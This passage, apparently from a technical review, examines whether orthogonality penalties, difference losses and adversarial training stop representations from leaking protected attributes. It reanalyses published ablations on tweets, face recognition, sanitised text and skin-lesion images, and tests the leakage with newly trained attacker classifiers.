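Sarhan and colleagues trained attackers for their ablation. Their network has common layers followed by two branches, one producing a shared representation for the task and the other a private representation for the attribute. Each branch outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for every feature, and the network samples the representation from the normal distribution they define. One classifier predicts the task label from the shared representation, and another predicts the attribute from the private one.

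To separate the representations, Sarhan and colleagues choose a fixed normal distribution for each, called a prior. In two dimensions, the prior for the shared representation is centred on (1, 0) and the one for the private representation on (0, 1), both with standard deviation 1. The loss for each branch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its prior, which for a prior centred on $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\Big((\mu_k-m_k)^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\Big).$$

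It is zero only if the branch outputs the prior's mean and standard deviation for every input, in which case the representation carries no information. Training balances keeping this quantity small against predicting the labels.

Another term, the entropy loss, applies an attribute classifier to the shared representation and trains the network to make that classifier give every value of the attribute the same probability. It has the same purpose as an adversary, but gradient reversal trains the network to increase the classifier's error rather than its uncertainty.

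#### Why the means do not keep the representations apart

The two centres are perpendicular, but the loss does not compare each input's shared representation with its private one. Suppose that the first shared number averages 1.5 for AAE tweets and 0.5 for SAE tweets, and that the second private number does the same. If the groups are equally large and the other two numbers average zero, the overall averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular as intended. Yet dialect can still be predicted from both representations. If the shared number has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a cut-off at 1 identifies the dialect of 69% of tweets. The original difference loss would penalise this overlap, because the covariance of the two numbers is 0.25.

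The divergence for each of these representations is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, and it would be the same if both priors were centred on (0, 0) and the averages moved with them. The position of the centre has no effect on what the representation can contain, because the last layer of a branch can add 1 to a number for every tweet and a classifier can subtract it again.

The divergence limits the total amount of information, whatever it is about. This could reduce leakage when the task needs very little information, but it would also reduce useful content.

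The entropy loss has a different weakness, at least in the printed formulas. Sarhan and colleagues use the same symbol for the classifier that predicts the attribute from the private representation and the one that the entropy term applies to the shared representation. They train this classifier to minimise both losses, so it learns to predict the attribute from the private representation and to give uncertain predictions for the shared one. No classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the shared representation. The classifier can satisfy the entropy term by learning to ignore the information in the shared representation, and the different centres of the two representations make them easier to distinguish. Their program may have used a separate adversary, which would avoid the problem.

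#### What the ablation found

Sarhan and colleagues used five datasets, two of which concern protected attributes:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to hide |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records | Good or bad credit risk | Gender |
| Adult census records | Income above or below $50,000 | Gender |
| Extended YaleB photographs | Which of 38 people is shown | Which of 5 directions the light comes from |
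| CIFAR-10 images | Living or non-living | Which of 10 classes |
| CIFAR-100 images | Which of 20 broad categories | Which of 100 classes |

After training, they froze the network and trained a new attacker, with the same architecture as the attribute classifier, on the shared representation. They compared the full method with an ordinary task classifier and with versions that lacked the entropy loss, the divergence terms, the perpendicular centres, or both the entropy loss and the divergence terms.

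On four of the five datasets, neither the entropy loss alone nor the divergence terms alone noticeably improved on the version with neither, but combining them reduced leakage. On CIFAR-10, the divergence terms alone hid the classes better than the full method did, though task accuracy was 0.26 points lower. The limit on total information may explain this exception. Telling living from non-living things takes less than one bit, while naming one of 20 categories takes more than four, so a tight limit that still allows the CIFAR-10 task leaves little room for other information.

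The example above illustrates the reason Sarhan and colleagues give for the general result, which is that orthogonality by itself "does not enforce independence." Similarly, in *MultiLoReFT* (2026), a method for data that combine two types of input, orthogonality alone was enough to recover what was specific to each type, but recovering what the types shared also required a separate loss for statistical independence. That experiment measured how well the representations predicted their intended labels, so it does not test whether they hide a protected attribute.

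In the ablation, the version with neither loss still leaked less than the ordinary task classifier on three of the five datasets. Sarhan and colleagues conclude that adding an attribute classifier is enough to hide some information. This is puzzling, because in their formulas the attribute error doesn't train the common layers, so without the other losses the private branch can't affect the shared representation. Either the program differed from the formulas, or the reduction came from something else, such as the random sampling of the representation or chance differences between runs. If it came from something else, differences of that size are weak evidence about the effect of any component.

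The comparison also favours the full method, because Sarhan and colleagues tuned the settings for that method and then used them for every version. They chose the settings partly by the attacker's accuracy, and they found that leakage on the census data depended strongly on how the loss weights changed during training.

#### How much the task itself gives away

On the CIFAR datasets, the attribute is a finer version of the task label, so any useful representation must reveal something about it. Someone who knows that an image shows a living thing can guess "frog" and will sometimes be right. With $n$ equally common classes in $k$ categories, this person picks one class for each category and is right for $k$ of the $n$ classes. If the category comes from a classifier with accuracy $a$, and its errors are spread evenly over the classes, the expected accuracy is

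$$a\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

Both datasets have a ratio $k/n$ of 0.2. For the full method, the task accuracies of 0.9725 and 0.7074 give 0.195 on CIFAR-10 and 0.141 on CIFAR-100. The attackers reached 0.191 and 0.145:

| Dataset and network | Task accuracy | Class accuracy expected from the task alone | Attacker's class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | 97.8% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
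| CIFAR-10, full method | 97.3% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary classifier | 72.0% | 14.4% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 70.7% | 14.1% | 14.5% |

The full method's figures match the expected ones to within the sampling error of about 0.4 points for 10,000 test images. This is a better result than the raw accuracies suggest. The attackers' accuracies were above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, but the task label would account for almost all of the difference. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, the attacker's accuracy was 16 points higher than the task label would explain, and the full method removed nearly all of that excess. The combination of losses produced this result, and a stronger attacker might still recover more.

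The results for the photographs are weaker. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) reports that Sarhan and colleagues' method identified the person in 84% of photographs, while the attacker identified the direction of the light in 52%. Guessing among five equally common directions would be right 20% of the time, and knowing who is in the picture should not help. Klein and Nabi's own adversarial method, which uses a modified entropy loss, identified 90% of the people and brought the attacker down to 20%.

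For the two datasets about people, the measurements hardly distinguish good protection from bad. Always guessing the more common gender is right for 67% of the census records, and Sarhan and colleagues' attacker was right for 68.3%. They also list 66% for an ordinary variational autoencoder, a network that is trained to reconstruct its input and does nothing to hide gender. If an attacker does no better than guessing on an unprotected representation, its failure on a protected one is not evidence of protection. On the credit records, the attacker reached 71%, compared with 72.7% for an earlier method. The whole dataset has 1,000 people, so the difference is at most 17 people.

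### Hiding where a text came from

DiSan, the text sanitiser whose Gaussian lemma does not cover its own penalty, provides the most direct test of how removing the penalty affects leakage. It is meant for organisations that want to share passages from their documents without revealing private details or their house style. Liu, Zhou and colleagues simulated seven organisations by dividing synthetic financial documents by type, so that one had annual reports and audits, for example, and another had supply agreements. The attribute to hide is the organisation a text came from.

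A pretrained language model encodes the text, and two linear layers turn the result into a shared stream and a private stream. A decoder uses both streams to generate a sanitised version of the text, and the organisation releases only this version when it answers a request. Besides the squared-cosine penalty, training includes adversaries that predict the source. The ablation measures what the penalty adds to a system that already has other ways of hiding the source.

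An attacker identified the source from the shared stream with an accuracy of 0.277 when the penalty was used and 0.338 when it wasn't. Guessing among seven equally common sources gives 0.143, so the penalty removed about a third of the leakage that this attacker could find.

In the ablation, an attacker identified the source from the private stream about equally well with the penalty (0.874 accuracy) and without it (0.875). This shows that the private stream holds source information even without the penalty, although Liu, Zhou and colleagues take the high accuracy in their experiment as confirmation that the penalty moves the information there.

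A second measurement of the complete system casts doubt on the size of the effect. In the main table of attacks, accuracy on the shared stream is 0.18, not 0.277, although both attacks have the same name and are described as using the same type of classifier. The paper does not explain this difference of almost 0.10, which is larger than the 0.06 difference between the versions with and without the penalty.

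The figure of 0.18 may not mean much by itself either, because the same attack had an F1 score of only 0.05. F1 combines precision (the share of texts assigned to a source that come from it) with recall (the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds), and here it is averaged over the seven sources. An attacker that named the same source every time and was right for 18% of the texts would score 0.04. So this attacker probably gave nearly the same answer for every text, which could mean that the shared stream contains little about the source or that the attacker learned badly.

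The penalty had a larger measured effect on personal details in the sanitised text. A program that detects details such as names, addresses and account numbers found an average of 0.13 per passage with the penalty and 0.97 without it, compared with 6.48 when the organisations shared their text unprotected. Such details appeared in 0.6% of final answers with the penalty and 1.4% without it, and the answers were about equally useful. This is some evidence that the penalty helps in this system, though it concerns explicit details rather than the source.

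When Liu, Zhou and colleagues fixed the decoder's mixing weight so that the private stream had more influence, the passages contained 1.24 personal details on average, and the accuracy of the attack on the shared stream rose to 0.401. Both figures are worse than those for the version without the penalty, so the mixing weight mattered more than the penalty.

#### The sanitised text

Another organisation receives the text, and classifiers could still identify the source of the financial documents from their sanitised versions. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an F1 score of 0.90 on the original documents and 0.89 on the sanitised ones. A neural classifier reached 0.87 and 0.86, respectively.

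Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain that the classifiers detect the type of document, since each organisation has its own types and an audit report remains recognisable as one after sanitising. They also treat each organisation's general role as public. To isolate style, they ran controlled tests with two sources at a time, where guessing gives 0.50. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.54 to 0.57 on the original text and 0.51 to 0.56 on the sanitised text. They conclude that the synthetic documents have little individual style even before sanitising.

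The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, we cannot tell from these documents whether DiSan removes style. It also makes the low accuracy on the shared stream harder to interpret. The decoder generates the text from the shared stream, the private stream and a compressed copy of the encoder's original output. If the text reveals the document type, at least one of these inputs must contain that information. If the shared stream contains it, the attacker missed information that would have identified the source. If only the other inputs contain it, the penalty may have kept it out of the shared stream, but the decoder still put it into the text.

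DiSan did much better on real emails from the energy company Enron, which have a lot of individual style. Liu, Zhou and colleagues took 500 emails from each of seven employees and tried to identify the author:

| Version of the emails | F1, word frequencies | F1, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 0.691 |
| Names and other details masked | 0.672 | 0.618 |
| Rewritten by StyleRemix, an earlier method for disguising authors | 0.737 | 0.664 |
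| Sanitised by DiSan | 0.221 | 0.203 |
| Guessing | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The masked version uses the best of three detection programs. The StyleRemix figures are for the better of its two modes. The other mode gave each author a different new style, which made the authors easier to identify than they were in the original emails.

This is strong evidence that DiSan's output hides the author from these two classifiers. But the test measures only attribution, and a system trained on financial documents might also hide an author by losing much of the email's content. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran the test on the complete system, so only the ablation on the synthetic documents measures how much the penalty contributes.

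## Attacks by newly trained classifiers

An ablation that measures leakage can miss some of it if the attacking classifier is too weak. Sarhan and colleagues attacked the shared representation with a single type of classifier, as did Liu, Zhou and colleagues in their work on DiSan. A more demanding test uses several types of classifier.

### How to run the test

For the tweet classifier, the test has five steps:

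1. Freeze the encoder so that it can't adapt to the attackers, and compute the shared representations of tweets with known dialect labels.
2. Divide the authors into two groups, keeping all tweets by the same author together.
3. Train several types of attacker on the first group's representations, such as logistic regression, a neural network with hidden layers, and a nearest-neighbour attacker, which copies the labels of the most similar representations.
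4. Measure how well each attacker predicts the dialect of the authors in the second group.
5. Compare the best result with what someone could guess without the representation.

Dividing the data by author matters most when the attribute belongs to the person, as gender does. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of hiding gender and ethnicity in face representations, the lists of numbers that a face-recognition system stores and compares. For one of the paper's models, a neural attacker was right about gender 88.7% of the time for people in the attacker's training data, but only 51.7% of the time for new people. It had mostly learned to recognise individuals. No method can prevent this without giving up recognition, because anyone who can identify a person from the representation can look up that person's gender if they already have a record of it.

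The groups may also differ in size, so Öztürk and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of each group's accuracy. An attacker that labels everyone male then scores 50%, regardless of the proportion of men.

The baseline in step 5 is higher than chance if the task labels reveal something about the attribute. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured such a baseline for a network that lists the objects in a photograph. An attacker that received only the correct list of objects guessed the gender of the person shown with 67.7% accuracy, because some objects, such as plates, appeared more often with women. The network makes mistakes, so the researchers randomly changed the correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the network, which lowered the attacker's accuracy to 60.5%. The attacker's accuracy was 70.5% on the network's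 actual outputs, so about 10 points of the leakage came from something other than the task labels.

### What success and failure mean

A successful attack on unseen people settles that information about the attribute remains, because the attacker has nothing else to work from. Öztürk and colleagues derive a lower bound on the amount. For two equally common groups and an attacker whose balanced accuracy $b$ is at least 50%, the representation contains at least

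$$1 + b\log_2 b + (1-b)\log_2(1-b)$$

bits of information about the group, out of a possible 1 bit. The bound is 0.76 bits at 96% accuracy and 0.01 bits at 56%. At 50% it is zero, which is true of every representation, so an attacker at chance level tells us nothing about how much information is left.

An attack may fail because of how the attacker was trained. Öztürk and colleagues trained a neural attacker on face representations that were all very close together, without rescaling their values or giving both genders equal weight. It classified every face as male and scored 50.0%. Another neural attacker, trained with both corrections, scored 70.4% on the same representations.

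A score slightly above chance can also be due to luck, especially when it is the best of several attempts. To measure this, Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the labels among the people in the test set 1,000 times and recalculated the best attacker's score each time. For gender, the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled scores ranged from 50.0% to 51.4%, depending on the model. They count gender leakage of up to 52.5% as near chance.

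### Adversaries at chance level

Elazar and Goldberg's warning led to this kind of test. It came from the run described earlier, in which the adversary was 49.0% accurate and a new attacker was 56.0% accurate. They list the gap as 5 points rather than 7, presumably because reversing the guesses of a 49% classifier gives 51%.

Their encoder was trained against an adversary without a difference loss or a private representation, so the result is not evidence about the penalty. The adversary was near 50% for all four pairs of task and attribute that they tried, but new attackers always did better:

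| Task and attribute | New attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | New attacker, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the leakage in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. Leakage may also be higher on new data. The attacker in the first row reached 59.7% on tweets that were not used to train the encoder.

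The encoder had not hidden the protected attributes even in its own training data. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on the representations of 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four pairs. The attackers' earlier success therefore can't be explained by the encoder and the adversary having memorised the training tweets and learned to hide the attributes only in those.

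Rare words seem to be part of the reason attackers can still recover dialect. The sentiment experiment was repeated ten times from different random starting points, and an attacker was trained on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right on 776 of these (82%). These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets that split the attackers evenly. A rare word appears in few training examples, so the adversary has few chances to weaken its association with a group. An average accuracy of 56% can therefore hide a set of tweets whose dialect is much easier to recover.

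Elazar and Goldberg also tried adversaries with larger hidden layers, but these did not reduce the leakage of dialect from the sentiment encoder. When they skewed the training data so that dialect and sentiment were correlated, the larger adversaries increased the leakage, with attackers reaching 64% to 69% accuracy, compared with 61% for the standard adversary. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% on balanced data, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. Han and colleagues later added a difference loss between the adversaries to make such groups more effective.

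Eight years later, Öztürk and colleagues found the same gap for faces. They trained an encoder to keep a classifier's gender predictions uncertain, and tried four weights for this objective. At every weight, the classifier's balanced accuracy was at most 51.8%, while a new neural attacker's was at least 62.2%.

In this version of their method, the training objective acted on a copy of the representation with random noise added, but the system stored the version without noise, scaled to length 1. They prove that an encoder can therefore meet the objective without changing the stored representation. If the encoder makes the vector very short, the noise drowns out the information in the copy, but the stored vector is scaled back to length 1 and keeps all of that information. As explained earlier, shrinking the vector also lowers an uncorrected difference loss.

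### How much the choice of attacker matters

Wang and colleagues tried several attackers on their object-recognition network and got similar accuracies. An attacker with one layer reached 68.8%, attackers with two layers reached 70.8% or 71.0% depending on their width, and one with four layers reached 70.5%. Training the four-layer attacker on a quarter of the data lowered its accuracy to 68.5%. They conclude that their estimate of leakage is robust, but still call it a lower bound on the true leakage.

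That conclusion may not extend to hidden representations. These attackers take as input the network's output scores for about 80 kinds of object. If each object is more common with one gender, adding up the evidence from the objects gives a good guess of gender, and extra layers improve it little.

How accurately gender could be predicted from face representations depended heavily on the choice of attacker. The table shows the balanced accuracy that Öztürk and colleagues measured on unseen people. The nearest-neighbour attacker uses the 51 most similar representations, and the last column gives the best result from any attacker they trained.

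| Representation | Logistic regression | Neural network | Nearest neighbours | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 numbers | 65.1% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| After LEACE, 512 numbers | 48.0% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Shortened to 22 numbers, without using gender labels | 52.3% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 58.4% |

LEACE edits the representations so that both groups have the same average. Logistic regression could then no longer predict gender, but the neural attacker predicted it as well as before. The same could happen with a difference loss, because even a zero penalty guarantees equal averages at best, as shown earlier. The comparison isn't exact, since LEACE edits finished representations, while a difference loss trains the encoder and might change other things too.

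The third row shows the result of keeping only the 22 directions in which the representations vary most. Shortening the representations this way removed far more gender information than LEACE did, even though it didn't target gender. But the system then recognised only 82.3% of pairs of photographs of the same person, down from 97.6%, at a setting where it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. When a method also shortens the representation, low leakage may be due more to the shortening than to the rest of the method.

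No single attacker was always the strongest. Öztürk and colleagues used four families: logistic regression, neural networks, nearest neighbours, and a support vector classifier that can draw curved boundaries. Among 196 settings of earlier methods, neural networks were strongest on 127 and the support vector classifier on 46, most of them with shortened representations. On the original representations, nearest neighbours were strongest for gender and neural networks for ethnicity. Even logistic regression was strongest on 14 of 41 settings of their own method, TEMPER, at high privacy weights.

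All four families can miss a weakness specific to one method. For example, PE-MIU cuts a face representation into blocks and stores them in a new random order for each photograph. With 32 numbers per block, the general attackers guessed ethnicity with at most 41.9% accuracy, where chance is 25%. An attacker that first worked out the original order of the blocks reached 79.7%.

Leakage also depends on the attacker's training data. TEMPER shortens the representation with a linear map trained to keep a classifier uncertain about the attribute. At a gender leakage of no more than 52.5%, it recognised 82.4% of same-person pairs, the best result of any method compared. But the attackers used to measure that leakage were trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on other people from the test collection, ethnicity leakage for one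 TEMPER setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. Every TEMPER setting they tested this way for ethnicity exceeded their near-chance limit, while one of the gender settings stayed within it.

### PFRNet: two representations without a difference loss

The comparison includes PFRNet, which has the same two-part structure as the tweet classifier. Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues designed it to divide a face representation into an identity part $c$ with 496 numbers and a gender part $p$ with 16 (*Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, 2020). A decoder reconstructs the original representation $x$ from both parts, but the face-recognition system uses only $c$.

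PFRNet has no orthogonality penalty. Let $\Delta_1(c)$ be the difference between women's and men's averages of each number in $c$, and $\Delta_2(c)$ the same difference for the squares of those numbers. With the settings that Bortolato and colleagues used, the training loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert + 0.01\sum_{a=1}^{2}\lVert\Delta_a(c)\rVert + 0.01\sum_{a=1}^{2}e^{-\lVert\Delta_a(p)\rVert^2}.$$

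The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes the identity part similar for women and men, and the third makes the gender part differ between them. No term compares $c$ with $p$, so results for PFRNet are not direct evidence about the difference loss. They are still relevant because PFRNet is trained directly for equal group averages, which a difference loss can produce only through the private representation. PFRNet is also trained for equal average squares, which a zero difference loss does not guarantee.

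In the original tests, PFRNet seemed to hide gender while making face recognition only slightly less accurate. Accuracy at recognising gender fell from 98.2% to 56.5% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and from 85.5% to 49.8% on Adience, another collection. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly rejects matching pairs at the same rate as it wrongly accepts non-matching ones, rose from 5.9% to 8.6% on CelebA and from 5.6% to 6.4% on Adience. Bortolato and colleagues wrote that PFRNet suppresses gender "regardless of the classifier used".

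The later evaluation contradicts this claim. Öztürk and colleagues tried ten weights for the second and third terms and called a setting usable if the system still recognised at least half of the same-person pairs. At every usable weight, the strongest attacker recovered gender with at least 92.9% accuracy, against 96.0% with no protection. For ethnicity the figures were 88.5% and 90.0%. The attacker's accuracy on gender came close to chance only when the system accepted fewer than one in 1,000 same-person pairs.

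Results were more favourable to PFRNet in some settings when the attacker was logistic regression, which Öztürk and colleagues identify as the attacker in the original paper. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.1, its accuracy for ethnicity fell from 37.0% to 28.8%, close to the chance level of 25%. But its accuracy for gender was 84.8% at the largest usable weight, compared with 65.1% on the unprotected representations. Logistic regression could not have reached that accuracy if women and men had the same average representation in its training data, so PFRNet had not met even its linear goal for gender at that weight.

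But reaching that goal would not have been enough. In the four clusters of tweets from the opening section, each number has the same average and the same average square in both groups, so PFRNet's second term would be zero. Yet the dialect can still be determined from the product of the two numbers. Matching the averages of higher powers of each number would not help either, because the dialect can be determined only from the two numbers together.

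Bortolato and colleagues published no code, so Öztürk and colleagues wrote their own version of PFRNet, with a different face network and different training photographs. These changes could explain some of the disagreement. However, Öztürk and colleagues point out that two earlier evaluations also recovered gender from PFRNet representations with nonlinear attackers, and one of these used representations that PFRNet's designers had supplied.

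One of the two was by Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, criticised earlier work for generally not considering specific attacks. Their attack relies on the fact that a representation useful for face recognition must keep different photographs of the same person close together. People with very similar representations also usually share attributes such as gender, so an attacker can protect a small set of labelled photographs with the same method, compare a stolen representation with each, and guess gender from the closest matches.

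### A penalty at three strengths

In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) used newly trained attackers to test an orthogonality penalty at several weights. The networks classify skin lesions and have two branches, one for the lesion and one for its context. The lesion branch produces a shared representation of only 16 numbers. The attackers try to recover which of two public collections of skin-lesion images, ISIC 2018 or PAD-UFES-20, an image came from.

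Tran compared 13 trained models: five with a penalty weight of 0, five with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 5. All of them also had an adversary trained to tell the two sources apart. Three new attackers then predicted the source from the lesion representation. Two were linear (logistic regression and a support vector machine), and the third was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each attacker used the standard settings of its software and was scored on images it had not trained on, using five-fold cross-validation.

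The results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values, the ranking score introduced earlier for correlated attributes, applied here to pairs of one PAD-UFES image and one ISIC image. If two PAD-UFES images score 0.5 and 0.9, and two ISIC images score 0.2 and 0.6, the PAD-UFES image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, even though the test set has more than twice as many ISIC images as PAD-UFES images.

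| Penalty weight | Models | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.741 | 0.740 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.800 |

The penalty did not measurably reduce leakage. The linear attackers did slightly better as the penalty's weight increased (p = 0.30), and the random forest did slightly worse at the highest weight (p = 0.70), but neither trend was statistically significant. The random forest beat both linear attackers at every weight, so the representation probably encoded some information about the source nonlinearly.

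The penalty did make the representation's variance more uneven across directions. Within a lesion class, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest rose from 76 on average at penalty weight 0 to 560 at weight 1 and 5,330 at weight 5, with almost no variance left in some directions. This need not hide what those directions encode, because an attacker can compensate by giving them larger weights, and a decision tree uses only the order of the values.

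Tran mainly wanted to know whether this training breaks the scores used to warn doctors when an image looks unlike the network's training images. These scores use no labels for the image source. One, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's representation is from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the data. Seven of the eight scores had AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.44 at every penalty weight. The eighth, which measures the network's confidence in its prediction, rose from 0.429 at weights 0 and 1 to 0.506 at weight 5.

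The trained attackers show that the representation still contained the source, though someone who tested for leakage with only these eight scores might conclude that it didn't. Even the scores contain some information about the source, because an AUROC of 0.40 becomes 0.60 when the ranking is reversed. At weight 0, for example, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 13.5 for ISIC test images and 8.6 for PAD-UFES images. The unfamiliar PAD-UFES images therefore looked more typical than the familiar ones, the opposite of what a warning system needs. The confidence score at weight 5 contained the least information about the source, although Tran treats its rise as a possible exception to the general failure.

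The audit is still limited evidence about the difference loss. With only 13 models, it could easily miss a small effect. Every model also had an adversary, so the audit only tests what the penalty adds to an adversary, and the penalty might do more on its own. Tran also doesn't give the penalty's formula or report whether the context branch had learned the image source. If it hadn't, the penalty would not have pushed the lesion branch to remove the source.

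Image source is not a protected attribute either, and it may be correlated with the diagnosis. If the two collections contain different mixtures of lesions, a classifier could partly predict the source even from a perfect lesion representation, and Tran gives no baseline for this. The paper also doesn't mention keeping patients separate, so photographs of the same patient may have appeared in both the attackers' training and test data, which could have inflated their scores. But the adversary had trained on the PAD-UFES collection, so leakage could be higher for images from a new clinic, as it was for Elazar and Goldberg's new tweets.

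The audit did not include a matching model trained without the adversary. The closest comparison is a single conventional network, from whose representation logistic regression recovered the source almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). But that network had a different architecture and training procedure, and its representation had 2,048 numbers instead of 16. The other models may therefore leak less partly or mostly because their representations are much shorter.

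## Whether predictions become fairer

A classifier's predictions are what matter to the people it labels, and those predictions may use only a small part of what an attacker could learn from the shared representation.

Researchers usually measure the fairness of predictions as a difference between groups. Besides demographic parity and the true-positive-rate gap, they use the true-negative-rate gap, which for the tweets compares how often the classifier correctly labels unhappy tweets in each dialect. Equalised odds requires both the true-positive-rate gap and the true-negative-rate gap to be zero.

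None of these measures rewards accuracy, so a classifier that guesses at random has no gaps. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) warns that the true-positive-rate gap is a poor indicator when the label and the attribute are correlated, because debiasing then lowers task performance too.

Leakage limits the gap in demographic parity but does not determine it. Tang and colleagues point out that the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' representations. That distance is $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the accuracy of the best possible attacker when the groups are the same size. The gap must be zero if $A$ is 50%, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 70 points if $A$ is 85%, depending on how the task classifier uses the representation. A method can therefore make predictions much fairer by changing what the classifier relies on, even if the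 attribute stays recoverable.

### Adversaries that look for different cues

Han and colleagues applied the difference loss between adversaries so that each would look for dialect in a different way. They used 200,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected, divided equally among the four combinations of dialect and sentiment. They then skewed the training data so that 40% were happy AAE tweets, 10% happy SAE, 10% unhappy AAE and 40% unhappy SAE. The test data stayed balanced. Labeling every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet unhappy would therefore be right 80% of the time on the training data but only 50% on the test data.

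A frozen network called DeepMoji, trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, turned each tweet into 2,304 numbers. Han and colleagues trained two further layers and a sentiment classifier on top. They ran each method ten times from different random starting points and used a linear attacker to measure leakage. The table gives averages and standard deviations, in per cent or percentage points. Null-space projection repeatedly removes the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict dialect.

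| Method | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | True-negative-rate gap | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 70.1 ± 0.2 |
| Null-space projection | 68.5 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.3 | 40.7 ± 5.0 | 66.6 ± 0.9 | 66.2 ± 0.8 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 | 84.3 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 2.2 |
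| Three adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 | 85.3 ± 0.5 | 63.2 ± 3.6 |
| Three adversaries and difference loss | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 84.5 ± 0.5 | 61.1 ± 2.3 |

Compared with standard training, the full method cut the true-positive-rate gap from 31.8 to 8.4 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5%, but leakage from the hidden layer fell only from 85.6% to 84.5%. Han and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives meaningful privacy. They attribute this partly to the frozen encoder, although the two trainable layers above it could in principle have removed information about dialect.

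One adversary produced most of the improvement in fairness, accounting for 18.8 points of the 23.4-point fall in the true-positive-rate gap. Using three adversaries without the difference loss was not clearly better than using a single adversary, since one gap shrank slightly and the other grew.

Adding the difference loss to the three adversaries reduced the true-positive-rate gap by a further 3.6 points and the true-negative-rate gap by 7.0. With ten runs per method, the standard error of each of these differences is about 1.2 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.4-point rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The results also varied less between runs, which Han and colleagues count as a second benefit.

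This is some of the best evidence that a difference loss improves predictions, but the comparison slightly favours the loss, because Han and colleagues tuned its weight between $10^{-4}$ and $10^4$ while the plain ensemble had no matching setting to tune. The best weight also depended on the number of adversaries. The loss sums over all ordered pairs of adversaries, 6 for three adversaries and 56 for eight, so the same weight gives the loss far more influence in a large ensemble. When the weight was close to zero, ensembles of three, five and eight adversaries performed about equally well, so extra adversaries alone added little.

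The 8.4-point gap covers only happy tweets. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* also combines the gaps for several labels into a single score, their root mean square. By that score, the full method reduced bias from 41.0 to 18.5 points, a large improvement but a less impressive one than the result for happy tweets alone.

The two gaps also explain most of the leakage from the output. If both gaps follow the skew of the training data, the standard network labels AAE tweets happy more often than SAE tweets by the average of the two gaps, 40.1 points. Guessing "AAE" when the label is happy and "SAE" otherwise is then right 70.1% of the time, which matches the leakage Han and colleagues measured. For the full method, the same calculation gives 58.3%, below the measured 61.1%, perhaps because the attacker had access to the network's scores and not just its labels.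 This calculation doesn't work for the hidden layer, which can hold dialect information that the sentiment classifier ignores.

Null-space projection had the lowest hidden-layer leakage in the table but left a true-positive-rate gap of 25.1 points. Han and colleagues also tested DeepMoji without further training, by sorting its emojis into happy and sad. It leaked dialect 92.1% of the time, more than any method in the table, but its true-positive-rate gap was only 0.5 points. However, it classified sentiment with only 61.4% accuracy and had a true-negative-rate gap of 18.0 points.

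### Why accuracy rose

It may seem odd that making a classifier fairer also made it more accurate. The reason is probably the balanced test set, where using dialect as a clue to sentiment no longer pays. The published figures allow a rough check of what would happen on test data with the same skew as the training data. Happy AAE and unhappy SAE tweets would each rise from 25% to 40% of the data, and the other two kinds would fall to 10%. If both gaps follow the skew, accuracy changes by

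$$0.15 \times (\text{true-positive-rate gap} + \text{true-negative-rate gap}).$$

The standard network would then score 83.6% and the full method 79.5%, so their order would reverse.

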